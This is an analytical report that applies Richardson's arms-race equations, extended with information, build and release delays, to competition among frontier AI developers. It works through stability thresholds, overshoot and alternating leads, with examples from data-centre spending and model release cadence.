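# Release cycles, intelligence lags and overshoot in frontier AI competition

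## What is being raced over, and what overshoot and oscillation mean

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. They compete for customers, researchers and prestige, and some governments treat the contest as a matter of national security. Each developer learns about its rivals late and needs years to turn money into working data centers. In many systems, late reactions cause swings or carry the system past the point where anyone wanted to stop. Whether that happens in AI depends on which actions developers take in response to their rivals, and how fast.

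Amazon's data centre near New Carlisle, Indiana, illustrates the time scales. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and within a few months Amazon was in talks with electrical utilities about a site for AI, according to Weise and Metz in *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*. By the end of May 2023 more than a dozen Amazon employees had visited farmland near New Carlisle, and by early 2024 the company owned it. *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a timeline that the research group Epoch AI bases on satellite images and regulatory filings, puts the start of land clearing in February 2024 and the first seven working buildings in June 2025, two years after the visit and about two and a half after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic, a frontier developer in which Amazon has invested $8 billion, uses the site. By October 2026 the site had computing power equal to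 about 818,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects the next group of buildings to start work in March 2028.

The order of events does not prove that ChatGPT prompted Amazon to build. Amazon had been designing AI chips since 2016 and renting out computing for even longer. In other cases the motive is on record. Confino (2024) describes a 2019 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told his superiors that competitors' progress in AI had him "very, very worried", an exchange that eventually set off the company's AI investment. Some reactions are much quicker. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", an order to drop lower-priority work, in December 2025, two weeks after Google released a stronger model. A company can reassign its engineers in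 two weeks, much faster than it can open a data center.

### Spending, compute and capability

People who speak of an AI race may mean any of three quantities, and these behave quite differently when a developer changes its mind.

Yearly spending can fall as easily as it rises. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In the same month as that count, Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A cut in spending can therefore result from supply delays rather than a decision to invest less.

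Compute, the chips and data-center capacity that developers use to train and run models, is a stock that builds up from past spending and wears out over years. If a developer starts with 100 units, loses a fifth of its stock each year to age, and adds 40 new units in the first year, 30 in the second and 20 in the third, its stock goes to 120, 126 and 121 even though its additions halve. Someone who counts chips will therefore still see a boom well after the boom in orders has ended.

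Capability, or what the models can do, rarely falls, because a developer keeps the models it has trained and the methods it has learned. Only the lead, the difference between one developer's capability and another's, can swing. Money does not turn into capability at a fixed rate. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) treats military spending as an input and notes that countries differ in how much capability they get for it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of two economic blocs competing over human-level AI, accordingly tracks separate gaps in technology quality, deployment and hardware.

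### Richardson's two equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race is a pair:

x' = ky − ax + g

y' = lx − by + h

For two AI developers, A and B, the symbols can carry these meanings:

- x and y are the efforts of A and B, here their yearly spending on the race. One unit might stand for $50 billion a year.
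- x' and y' are the rates at which those efforts change.
- k is A's reaction strength: how strongly A raises its effort for each unit of B's effort, per year. B's reaction strength is l.
- a is A's restraint: how strongly cost and fatigue pull A's own effort down, per year. B's restraint is b.
- g is the push on A's effort that does not depend on B, such as ambition or eager investors. The same push on B is h.

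Richardson thought of g and h as feelings between nations about matters other than arms. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), he allowed either to be negative and warned that treating large groups as deterministic is a "caricature".

The meaning of a is less settled than the list suggests, and Smith gives three readings: fatigue (Richardson's own), the speed at which a country moves towards the level it wants, and bureaucratic inertia. Speed of adjustment is probably the easiest to picture for a company. A's target effort is then g/a + (k/a)y, a fixed base plus k/a times what B spends, and A closes the gap to that target at rate a.

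A resting level is a pair of efforts at which neither side changes anything. Setting x' and y' to zero gives ax = ky + g and by = lx + h, and substituting one into the other yields

x* = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y* = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

With g and h positive, these levels are positive only if ab > kl. If A spends one more unit of effort, B wants to spend l/b more in response, and A then wants to spend a further (k/a)(l/b). When that product is below 1, which is the same condition as ab > kl, each round of responses is smaller than the last and the race settles at these levels. When it is above 1, each round is larger than the last and both efforts grow without limit. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, call ab > kl the "survival basis", though they also prove that long delays can destabilize a race that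 meets it.

Suppose the developers are identical, with a = 1, k = 0.6 and g = 1. (Both constant pushes are now g, so h can denote the release interval, the time between one developer's successive frontier models.) If the two start with equal effort, x' = 1 − 0.4x, and the resting level is 1/0.4 = 2.5. A developer with no rival would rest at g/a = 1, so mutual reaction accounts for the other 1.5. Starting from zero, each developer's effort reaches 0.8 after one year, 1.4 after two and 2.2 after five, then approaches 2.5 without passing it.

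The model does not oscillate either, for a reason given in the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*. Disturbances grow or fade at rates λ that solve λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Oscillation requires complex roots, but this equation always has two real roots when the constants are positive. In the worked case the roots are −0.4 and −1.6 per year, so a disturbance to the developers' combined effort halves in about 21 months, and a difference between their efforts halves in about five months.

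A's effort can still rise and fall once. If B suddenly spent 2 units more, A's effort would climb from 2.5 to just under 3 in about 14 months, then fall along with B's. A would be responding to B's current spending throughout, rather than to outdated information, and the rise and fall would not repeat.

With k = 1.2, the formula gives a resting level of −5, which is impossible because effort can't be negative, and effort grows from any positive start. Reluctance does not necessarily prevent escalation. If k stays at 1.2 but g is −0.5, each developer would wind down if left alone. The resting level is 2.5 again, but it is now a tipping point. Two developers that start below it both reduce their efforts to zero, while two that start above it escalate. The lecture notes quote Richardson's suspicion that much of what people blame as aggressive intention (g) is really defensiveness (k).

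The outcome also depends heavily on what a developer reacts to. Suppose A responds to the gap between B's effort and its own, K(y − x), instead of to all of B's effort. A's own spending then restrains it twice, through a and through K, and *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that such a race always settles. With K = 0.6 in the worked case, it settles at 1, the same level as a developer without a rival. Richardson thought this version inadequate for nations, because arms races do occur. It seems less clear whether it is inadequate for AI developers. A firm that only wants to keep up escalates much less than one that feels threatened by every data center a rival opens.

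### Four patterns

The words "overshoot" and "race" cover several different paths. The series below are invented, with one figure per period.

| Pattern | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | Effort or capacity rises above the level its owners would choose with current information, and later falls back or waits for demand | Chosen level 2.5; effort 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 3.4, 2.8, 2.5 |
| Oscillation | Effort swings repeatedly above and below a resting level; the swings may fade, persist or grow | Resting level 2.5; effort 3.5, 1.7, 3.1, 2.0, 2.9, 2.2 (fading) |
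| Alternating lead | Rivals overtake each other in turn, while their combined effort need not swing | Capability of A: 10, 10, 14, 14, 18, 18; of B: 8, 12, 12, 16, 16, 20 |
| Runaway race | Effort grows without a resting level, because mutual reaction outweighs restraint | a = 1, k = 1.2, g = 1; effort 1.0, 2.3, 4.0, 5.9, 8.4, 11.3 |

Overshoot means having more capacity than the owners would choose with current information, so high spending alone is not enough. It also doesn't require capacity or use to fall. For example, a developer may own 4 units of capacity while customers use 2.5, then 3.2, then 4. In November 2025, when OpenAI had pledged $1.4 trillion for data centers over eight years, Altman said the company's risk of having too little computing power was "more significant and more likely" than its risk of having too much, according to Business Today (2025). Such a forecast can be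 sensible when a company orders a data center and still leave it with an overshoot when the building opens.

In the alternating-lead example, the lead changes hands every period, while the sum of the two capabilities rises by a steady 4. Each developer's spending could be constant throughout. At least one such exchange has happened in practice. OpenAI declared a code red in December 2025, three years after Google declared its own over ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025). The two declarations show that the pressure shifted from one company to the other, but not whether either company's budget rose and fell.

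Richardson tested his equations on a historical case of the runaway race. The combined defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Richardson treated the two alliances as identical racers, fitted a straight line to the yearly increases and got k − a ≈ 0.73 per year, with growth starting from a base of about £195 million. The excess over that base roughly doubled every year, from £4 million in 1909 to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and then £94 million in 1913. The line fits strikingly well, but it was fitted to only four points.

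Without delays, Richardson's two equations can settle or run away, but they cannot produce lasting swings. Three lags might make such swings possible. The release lag arises because developers release models at intervals, so rivals see steady progress as occasional jumps. The information lag is the time between a rival gaining a capability and others learning of it. The build lag is the time between committing to data-center capacity and being able to use it.

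### Where AI firms differ from Richardson's states

Richardson described states buying arms, which bring in no revenue, whereas data centers do. Prasad Kalyanaraman, an Amazon vice president, told Weise and Metz that if AI development stalled, the New Carlisle site could serve customers instead, and that Amazon expected to use the same machines for several purposes anyway. Alphabet and Microsoft both reported strong cloud growth in October 2026 while their infrastructure spending climbed, according to Miller (2026) in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*. Customer demand belongs in g, a term that Richardson held constant in his equations but that plainly changes for these firms.

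Profit also weakens restraint. The term −ax represents the restraining effect of cost, but revenue from one round of spending can pay for the next, which weakens that effect or even reverses it. Sytsma models such a loop, in which a leading bloc earns more from its AI and spends the gains on more hardware. In the simplest version, early leads fade only if the gaps in technology and deployment shrink on their own faster than they widen each other, a condition similar in form to ab > kl. Smith cites a more radical argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that increasing returns to scale in weapons should mean abandoning Richardson's approach, because a race may then have several resting levels and could jump between them.

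There are also more than two frontier developers. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them would be stable. If a third developer with a = 1 and g = 1 joins the worked example, and each developer reacts with strength 0.6 to each of its two rivals, total reaction is 1.2 against a restraint of 1. This produces the runaway series in the table, although any two of the three would settle at 2.5 on their own. The example assumes that each developer responds to the sum of its rivals' efforts. If each responds only to its strongest rival, adding the third developer does not change the outcome.

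Smith reports that even for states, most surveys find limited evidence that stable equations of this type describe military spending. The equations fit India and Pakistan better than most, but the pattern seemed to break down after 1997, around the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and company boards presumably do think before they commit tens of billions of dollars. The model is more useful for working out where a given set of reactions would lead than for forecasting budgets.

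It is also hard to infer rivalry from growth. Two countries' arms may grow exponentially because each is reacting to the other, but Smith points out that the growth may equally come from pressures inside each country, or from both responding to a third country. Four companies that see the same surge in customers would raise their spending at the same time even if they ignored one another.

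## Which delays make a race oscillate

Richardson's model assumes that racers respond to each other's current effort, but real developers respond to what they know, some of which is old. A delay of τ (tau) years can enter Richardson's equations in the racer's reaction to its rival, ky, or in its own restraint, −ax. If only the reaction is delayed, a race that would otherwise settle still settles, however long the delay. Delayed restraint can destabilize the same race, as can compensating for old information by projecting the rival's trend forward.

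The general theorems below come from the papers named beside them. The short proofs, the split into combined effort and lead, the analysis of trend projection and the worked figures are this report's own.

### Seeing a rival late

Suppose that A knows B's effort only as it was τ years ago but feels its own costs at once, and that B is in the same position:

x' = ky(t−τ) − ax + g

y' = lx(t−τ) − by + g

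Here t is the present and y(t−τ) is B's effort τ years earlier. The resting levels are the same as without a delay, because old and current figures agree once nothing is changing. Whether the race returns to them depends on the values of λ that solve

(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl·e^(−2λτ)

The real part of λ is the rate at which a disturbance grows or fades, and the imaginary part sets how fast it swings. Suppose some disturbance does not fade, so the real part is zero or more. Then |λ + a| is at least a and |λ + b| is at least b, so the left side has a size of at least ab. The exponential has a size of at most 1, so the right side has a size of at most kl. If ab > kl, the two sides can't be equal, so every disturbance fades for every τ.

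The delay changes when each round of responses arrives but not its size, so the rounds shrink whether they take a week or three years. The same proof works if the two developers have different delays. The 2τ in the equation is the round-trip time, so if A sees B's actions after three months and B sees A's after two years, 27 months replaces 2τ.

*Diagonal dominance and harmless off-diagonal delays* (Hofbauer and So, 2000) proves that a race among any number of developers settles, however late they react to rivals, if each developer's prompt restraint outweighs the reactions among them. For three identical developers, this means a > 2k, where a is the strength of each developer's restraint and k is the strength of its reaction to each rival. With a = 1 and k = 0.3, the race therefore settles under any combination of these delays. The condition depends only on the size of the reactions, so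 the theorem also covers a developer that spends less when a rival spends more. Similarly, in standard models of oligopoly, where a few firms set their output by watching one another, late information about a firm's own output can undermine stability, but late information about rivals' output does not.

Delayed information slows a runaway race but doesn't stop it. With k = 1.2 and a = 1, effort eventually grows at 0.2 per year without a delay and at about 0.09 per year with a one-year delay, so the doubling time rises from about 3.5 years to 7.4.

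### Combined effort and the lead

For identical developers, adding and subtracting the two equations separates two questions that talk of "oscillation" tends to mix up. Let s = x + y be the combined effort and d = x − y be A's lead in effort. Then

s' = ks(t−τ) − as + 2g

d' = −kd(t−τ) − ad

The delayed term has opposite effects in these two equations. Past combined effort increases effort now, while a past lead prompts a response that reduces the lead.

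Combined effort rises from zero without overshooting. Each developer adjusts its effort towards a target that depends on its rival's effort τ years ago. As long as that earlier effort was below the resting level, the target is too, so the developer's own effort can't cross that level. The delay therefore keeps effort lower during the rise than it would be with current information. In the worked case, where a = 1, k = 0.6 and g = 1, a one-year delay gives efforts of 0.63 after one year, 1.0 after two and 1.8 after five, compared with 0.8, 1.4 and 2.2 without the delay.

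The lead can alternate. Writing d = e^(−at)·w removes the prompt restraint and leaves w' = −k·e^(aτ)·w(t−τ), an equation in which a quantity corrects itself using only its own past value. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out how such equations behave. If the product of correction strength and delay is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, the quantity can decline smoothly to zero. Above 1/e it must swing from one side to the other. The lead in the race therefore changes hands repeatedly once

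kτ·e^(aτ) > 1/e

In the worked case this happens when τ exceeds 0.41 years, or about five months. The proof above shows that the changes of lead always fade.

The oscillations also fade quickly. Suppose that A has outspent B by one unit, or $50 billion a year, for at least a year, that their combined effort is steady, and that each sees the other's spending a year late. The two draw level after just under a year, but B is still responding to A's old lead and so overtakes A. B's lead peaks about eight months later at 0.16 units, or $8 billion a year. A retakes the lead after almost three years, by an amount too small to notice.

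This lead is in current spending, but capability depends more on cumulative spending. From the start of the example until their budgets are equal, A outspends B by about $21 billion. B makes up only about $9 billion of that while its budget is larger. Delayed information about a rival can therefore make two budgets cross without the developers' models ever overtaking each other.

### Restraining oneself late

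Restraint can be prompt if a stands for speed of adjustment, because a company knows its own spending without spying on anyone. But if a stands for fatigue, restraint comes only when the costs become a strain. A developer that signs a contract this year may not feel that strain until the bills arrive, and its investors may take even longer to lose patience. The delays in data-center orders have their own equation, but a simpler model already shows the problem with late restraint.

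Hill (1978), in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*, put the same delay in both places, and Faria and Martynyuk re-examined the result:

x' = ky(t−τ) − ax(t−τ) + g

y' = lx(t−τ) − by(t−τ) + g

A developer that has just reached its resting level feels only the lower costs of τ years ago, so it keeps expanding. By the time it feels the costs of the resting level, it is already above that level, and the same delay then makes it cut too far.

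Faria and Martynyuk's proof turns on a substitution. Disturbances in this race solve

λ² + (a + b)λ·e^(−λτ) + (ab − kl)·e^(−2λτ) = 0

Multiplying by e^(2λτ) and writing z = λ·e^(λτ) gives z² + (a + b)z + (ab − kl) = 0, which is the equation for the race without delays. A disturbance that would fade at rate r without a delay therefore follows u' = −r·u(t−τ) with one. Haskovec's thresholds apply directly:

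- up to rτ = 1/e, the disturbance can fade smoothly;
- between 1/e and π/2, it swings and fades;
- above π/2, it swings more and more widely.

The upper limit also applies outside arms races. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) derives it for systems of interacting populations that share one delay.

Since the largest r reaches π/2 first, the disturbance that a prompt race would correct fastest is the first to get out of hand. Faria and Martynyuk's threshold for the whole race, when ab > kl, is

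τ < π·[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)]

Hill's condition, by their account, puts the limit three times as high. For identical developers the square root is 2k and the correct threshold reduces to

τ < π / (2(a + k))

With a = 1 and k = 0.6 per year, the swings grow once the delay exceeds 0.98 years. Hill's version of the formula puts this limit at 2.9 years, so using it would wrongly class a two-year delay as safe.

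The rates without delay are a − k = 0.4 per year for combined effort and a + k = 1.6 per year for the lead. Each has its own thresholds.

| Quantity | Only the view of the rival is late | View and restraint are equally late |
|---|---|---|
| Combined effort | No overshoot from a low start, at any delay | Smooth up to 0.92 years; fading overshoot up to 3.9 years; growing swings beyond |
| Lead | Smooth up to 0.41 years; alternates and fades beyond | Smooth up to 0.23 years; alternates and fades up to 0.98 years; growing swings beyond |

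Combined effort starts to overshoot when the delay reaches 0.92 years, the point at which (a − k)τ equals 1/e. The overshoot is tiny at first, but with a two-year delay, two equal developers that start from zero each reach about 3.25 units in the fifth year, 30% above the resting level of 2.5. Their effort then falls to about 2.3 in the tenth year before settling at the resting level.

The limit of 0.98 years applies to the lead. If the delay is longer, any difference between the developers makes them overtake each other repeatedly, by a larger margin each time. Their combined effort can still settle, because one developer's excess offsets the other's shortfall. The smooth path just described, with its 30% overshoot, therefore requires two exactly equal developers. With a two-year delay, the lead would change hands about every 3.4 years, and each lead would be about 2.4 times the previous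 one.

Combined effort becomes unstable only when the delay reaches 3.9 years, where (a − k)τ = π/2. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026), a study of how roots steer, derives the length of a full cycle at this threshold, which is four times the delay. Racers therefore respond a quarter of a cycle late, so they push hardest towards the resting level just as they cross it and stop pushing when they are farthest from it. For combined effort, a full cycle would take almost 16 years, much longer than the time since ChatGPT's release.

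These thresholds shrink in proportion if the developers act faster. With a = 2 and k = 1.2, each is half as long. A faster developer does more before it learns the effects of its earlier actions, so a shorter delay is enough to make the race oscillate.

Stronger rivalry lowers the delay limit for the lead but raises the delay above which combined effort overshoots. If k rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while a stays at 1, the limit for the lead falls from 0.98 to 0.83 years, while the overshoot threshold rises from 0.92 to 3.7 years. The threshold rises because a race close to running away corrects its total so slowly that a late correction does little harm. The absence of overshoot does not indicate moderation, since the resting level also rises from 2.5 to 10.

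A race can also oscillate when the two developers react differently. In one of Faria and Martynyuk's examples, a = 2, k = 3, l = 0.25 and b = 1, so A reacts strongly to B and B barely reacts to A. If the rates are per year, the delay must stay below 0.63 years for the race to settle. At that limit, A's effort swings six times as far as B's, and in the opposite direction.

Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond a certain reaction time "peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it". This is not true of all delays. They use a single delay, τ, to cover intelligence gathering, parliamentary debate and factory construction, and apply it to restraint as well as reaction. When restraint is prompt, there is no such threshold.

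### When the two delays differ

A developer might follow its rivals closely and still be slow to feel its own costs. Let the view of the rival be current and let only restraint be late, by σ (sigma) years. Combined effort then follows s' = ks − as(t−σ) + 2g, and its swings begin to grow at

σ = arccos(k/a) / √(a² − k²)

In the worked case this limit is 1.16 years, compared with 3.9 years when both delays are equal. The lead, however, stays stable up to 2.8 years instead of 0.98. Prompt knowledge of a rival makes the lead more stable but the total less stable, because each developer escalates at once and restrains itself later. When both responses are late, the delayed escalation partly offsets the delayed restraint.

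Prompt restraint protects both quantities. *Stability in a Linear Delay System Without Instantaneous Negative Feedback* (Tang and Zou, 2002) gives a condition on restraint that guarantees stability whatever the delays between racers. The condition requires that aσ < 3/2 and that restraint exceed reaction by a margin that widens as σ grows. In the worked case, it guarantees that the race settles if restraint is no more than about 0.55 years late. This is stricter than necessary, since a direct calculation for two identical developers puts the exact limit at about 0.85 years, or ten months. Below that limit, the race settles whether the developers see each other after a week or after five years.

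Using a single delay is a simplification, because a company's costs arrive on many schedules and its information about a rival ranges from that morning's news to last year's accounts. Bernard and Crauste (2014), in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, showed that if a system of this kind is stable with one fixed delay, it is also stable with any spread of delays that has the same average. For identical developers, the result applies separately to combined effort and to the lead, so the thresholds of 3.9 and 0.98 years can safely be applied to average delays.

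A mixture of old and new information makes an escalating cycle much harder to produce, but mild overshoot can start at a shorter average delay. If the weight on past information falls off exponentially with age, Haskovec's figures imply that swings begin once r times the average delay exceeds 1/4, compared with 1/e for a fixed delay. For combined effort in the worked case, that lowers the threshold from 0.92 to 0.63 years. With this weighting, the swings never grow, whatever the average delay. At an average delay of two years, the overshoot is 21%, compared with 30% for a fixed delay of the same length, and it peaks about a year later.

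### Projecting a rival's trend

A developer that knows its information is old can try to correct it. If B was spending 2 units a year ago and its spending was rising by 1 unit a year, A can assume that B now spends 3. In the equations, A replaces y(t−τ) with y(t−τ) + τy'(t−τ):

x' = k[y(t−τ) + τy'(t−τ)] − ax + g

B makes the same projection, and restraint is again prompt. The projection can work well. With a = 1, k = 0.6 and a one-year delay, two developers that start from zero each reach 1.70 after three years, close to the 1.75 they would reach with current information. Without the projection, they would reach only 1.34.

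The cost is a new condition for stability. For identical developers, disturbances solve

λ + a = ±k(1 + λτ)·e^(−λτ)

with the plus sign for combined effort and the minus sign for the lead. For very rapid fluctuations λ is large, so a and 1 hardly matter and the equation becomes e^(λτ) ≈ ±kτ. Such a fluctuation changes in size by a factor of kτ every τ years. It fades only if

kτ < 1

Together with a > k, this is also enough. Write α for the real part of λ and β for its imaginary part, and suppose that α is zero or more. Then

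|λ + a|² − k²|1 + λτ|² = [(α + a)² − k²(1 + ατ)²] + β²(1 − k²τ²)

When a > k and kτ < 1, the bracket is positive and the last term is at least zero. The left side of the equation for λ then always exceeds the right, so no such disturbance can exist.

With k = 0.6, the limit is 1.67 years, or 20 months. A developer that used its old figures without projecting them forward would face no limit. Beyond the limit, each developer responds to a burst of growth with a larger one. With a two-year delay, for example, kτ is 1.2. If B's spending growth jumps by 1 unit a year, A sees this two years later, when the burst may be long over, but assumes that it has continued and raises its own growth by 1.2. Two years after that, B raises its growth by 1.44.

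Smoother estimates of the trend help keep the race stable. Suppose A and B measure the trend as the average change over the w years before their latest information, instead of the rate at one moment. A sufficient condition for stability is then k(1 + 2τ/w) < a, which in the worked case means a window more than three times as long as the delay. The race is therefore stable if the two developers see each other a year late and project a trend measured over four years. It can become unstable if a few dramatic months shape their forecasts and the delay is long. The equations can't show which case better describes a company planning against a rival's announced expansion, which is an empirical question.

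### Budget ceilings and the floor at zero

In linear equations an unstable swing grows forever, but real swings must stop growing at some point because budgets are limited and no developer can spend less than nothing. Smith notes that economists usually represent the budget constraint by adding a country's income to Richardson's equations, and that others assume a fixed stock of resources.

The oscillations need not stop altogether. *Response of an oscillatory differential delay equation to a single stimulus* (2015) describes a single quantity that falls in response to its own past level, where the response is bounded on one side. If the resting level is unstable, the system has a permanent cycle that crosses that level at intervals longer than the delay. A race involves two quantities, so this result is only a guide to it.

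In Faria and Martynyuk's analysis of two racers, a delay past the threshold produces a lasting cycle of limited size if reactions weaken as stockpiles become very large. If reactions strengthen instead, the swings aren't contained near the resting level, and a large enough shock can destabilize the race even when the delay is just short of the threshold. A budget ceiling is a case of weakening reactions, since a developer near its limit can respond only a little more to a rival. The analysis applies only close to the threshold and to reactions with a particular symmetry, so it doesn't guarantee a cycle in every bounded race.

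The bounds also shift the average level of effort. Over a complete cycle, the changes in effort add up to zero. If the floor at zero stops some cuts from taking full effect, it adds an upward push, and average combined effort must exceed its resting level to balance it. A ceiling that limits increases lowers the average. Swings in the lead can therefore change total effort. When one developer's swings become so wide that its effort hits zero, the other's excess no longer has a matching shortfall, and combined effort rises.

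In the worked case with a two-year delay in both reaction and restraint, if the lead peaks at 0.05 units, or $2.5 billion a year, it would need five more reversals over about 17 years to reach 4 units and put the trailing developer near zero. a and k are unlikely to stay constant for that long in an industry that changes this quickly. Growing swings are therefore a less likely outcome for AI than a single overshoot, which needs only one late correction.

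When restraint is prompt, both developers in a runaway race with a ceiling climb to their limits and stay there instead of cycling.

### No fitted values for AI

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a Richardson model with delays to data on AI developers. The values a = 1 and k = 0.6 are illustrative, as are the thresholds in years calculated from them.

Two recent works come closest. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a theoretical race between AI attack and defense, using a pair of equations in Richardson's tradition with a boundary between containment and runaway growth. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses estimates from AI data in a model of competing releases. In its example, each developer starts with 27% of the market. A developer that moves 0.3 standard deviations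 ahead of equal rivals in capability gets 46%, and one that falls 0.3 behind gets 14%. The gain from pulling ahead is larger than the loss from falling back, so a developer whose rivals keep pace would rather do either than stay level with them. This fits poorly with Richardson's equations, in which a racer adjusts smoothly to whatever its rival does. If the estimate is right, a developer may respond to a small deficit with a leap or a retreat, and a single k can't describe both.

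The military record gives little reason to assume that a fit would succeed. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, tested twelve supposed arms races for statistical links between the rivals' spending and found none in most of them. Where they found links, the traditional Richardson equations failed to describe them. Majeski and Jones proposed a more general model in which spending can depend on a rival's past spending at many lags.

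Such a model would be hard to estimate from data on AI. There were only about 16 quarters between ChatGPT's release and the autumn of 2026, and spending rose through most of them. Researchers can infer very little about delay from steady growth. For example, a race with a = 1, k = 1.2 and a one-year delay grows in the long run at about 0.093 per year, and so does a race with the same a, k = 1.093 and no delay. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a period in which one developer's spending changed direction, and the dates when its rivals found out.

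## Model releases as steps in the race

The delays in the previous section had a fixed length, but a developer that follows its rivals mainly through their released models faces a delay that varies. It drops to almost nothing on the day of each release, then grows by a day every day until the next one.

A model release brings in revenue and takes customers from rivals, who may respond for that reason alone. It also provides public evidence of the developer's capability, because anyone with access can test the model against others. If a developer releases a model every two months, the latest evidence is between zero and two months old, and one month old on average.

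Irregular gaps make the average age longer than half the average gap. If a developer releases after one month and then after five, the average gap is three months, but the newest reading is on average 2.2 months old instead of 1.5, because rivals spend most of their time waiting in the long gap. The average age equals the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice the sum of the gaps. In practice the correction can be small. Anthropic's Opus models came out 70, 42, 57 and 60 days apart between February and September 2026, which gives an average age of 29.5 days, compared with 28.6 days if the gaps had been equal.

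The discussion above measures age from the release date, although the developer finished the model earlier. Richardson's equations also describe effort, whereas a release reveals capability, so the mathematical models below make the generous assumption that rivals can work out a developer's current effort from what it releases.

### Seeing rivals only at releases

Let A and B both release every h years, on the same day. Between one release and the next, A responds to B's effort at the latest release, yₙ, but feels its own costs continuously:

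x' = k·yₙ − a·x + g

A's target therefore stays at (k·yₙ + g)/a until the next release, and A closes the gap to it at rate a. Write q = e^(−ah) for the share of that gap still left when the next model comes out. Then

xₙ₊₁ = q·xₙ + (1 − q)·(k·yₙ + g)/a

and B follows the same rule. Subtracting the two equations gives the lead in effort, d, and adding them gives S, the distance of combined effort from its resting level:

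dₙ₊₁ = [q − (k/a)(1 − q)]·dₙ

Sₙ₊₁ = [q + (k/a)(1 − q)]·Sₙ

If a > k, the bracket for S always lies between k/a and 1. Combined effort therefore moves towards its resting level without crossing it, however rare the releases are. The bracket for d lies between −k/a and 1, so a lead always fades too. It changes hands at every release if the bracket is negative, which happens when

h > (1/a)·ln((a + k)/k)

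With a = 1 and k = 0.6 per year, the threshold is 0.98 years. By coincidence, this is almost the same as the limit for a race with late restraint, which also rounds to 0.98 years. If both developers released every two years, a lead of 1 unit would become a deficit of 0.38 at the next release and a lead of 0.15 at the one after.

Stability doesn't depend on the release dates, which matters because real developers don't agree to release on the same day. No matter when B looks at a release by A, B's new target is only k/a times as far from the resting level as A's effort was. If the two take turns, half an interval apart, a direct calculation shows that the lead starts to swing from side to side at about 0.65 years, and that these swings also fade.

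### Resetting the budget once per generation

A company may also fix its own plans for a whole generation of models. Suppose that at each release A works out how fast it should be expanding or cutting, and keeps to that rate until the next release:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h·(k·yₙ − a·xₙ + g)

A now feels its own rising costs late, as well as seeing B late. The lead is multiplied by 1 − h(a + k) in each generation, and the distance of combined effort from its resting level by 1 − h(a − k). The lead therefore alternates above

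h = 1/(a + k)

or 0.63 years in the worked case, and its swings grow above

h = 2/(a + k)

or 1.25 years. Combined effort starts to overshoot only at 2.5 years, and its swings grow only beyond 5.

With one release a year, successive leads would be 1, −0.6, 0.36 and −0.22. With one every 18 months, they would be 1, −1.4, 1.96 and −2.74.

In any race with a > k, the swings grow only if A overshoots the target it has just calculated, which is an odd way to plan. The rule above moves A's effort by ah times the distance to its target, so A overshoots when ah is more than 1, and the threshold for growing swings is higher still. A board that approves a *level* of spending would presumably stop at its target, in which case the lead is multiplied by −k/a, or −0.6, and its swings fade. A company can more easily overshoot if it approves a *rate*, such as a certain number of new staff every month until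 the next model ships.

When releases are two months apart, neither way of modelling them changes the result much. After a year, a lead would shrink to 20% of its original size if both developers had current information, to 18% if they saw each other only at releases, and to 16% if they also reset their budgets only then. The lead closes slightly faster in the last two cases because each developer keeps responding to an earlier, larger lead.

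The lead would alternate at that interval only if the developers acted much faster than a = 1. If k stays at 0.6 times a, then a must exceed 3.75 per year when budgets also move in steps, and 5.9 when they don't. Developers would have to close about two-thirds of the gap to a target within three months in the first case and two in the second. That is plausible for staff and existing chips, but not for new data centers.

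### How often developers release

Published figures for the release interval range from days to several months, largely because people count different things. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship text and reasoning models, including minor versions, from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between consecutive releases across all seven fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026. As Segreto points out, most of that fall occurred because more companies were releasing models. The average gap also fell within individual companies, from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026 at OpenAI, and from 116 to 55 to 29 at Anthropic.

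Stricter rules for counting releases give longer gaps between them. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) left out minor checkpoints and counted six major releases by Anthropic and five by OpenAI in the year to June 2026. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) counted only models that beat their developer's previous best score on a benchmark. It started with 24 benchmarks and dropped four, mostly because they tracked minor updates instead of proper releases. On three of the remaining 20, it ignored later scores once the benchmark no longer distinguished between frontier models.

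| What counts as a release | Period | Gap at OpenAI, days | Gap at Anthropic, days | Other developers, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagships, including minor versions (Segreto) | January to mid-July 2026 | 35 | 29 | |
| Major versions (SwiftAlerts) | Year to June 2026 | 73 | 61 | Google 91, DeepSeek 183 |
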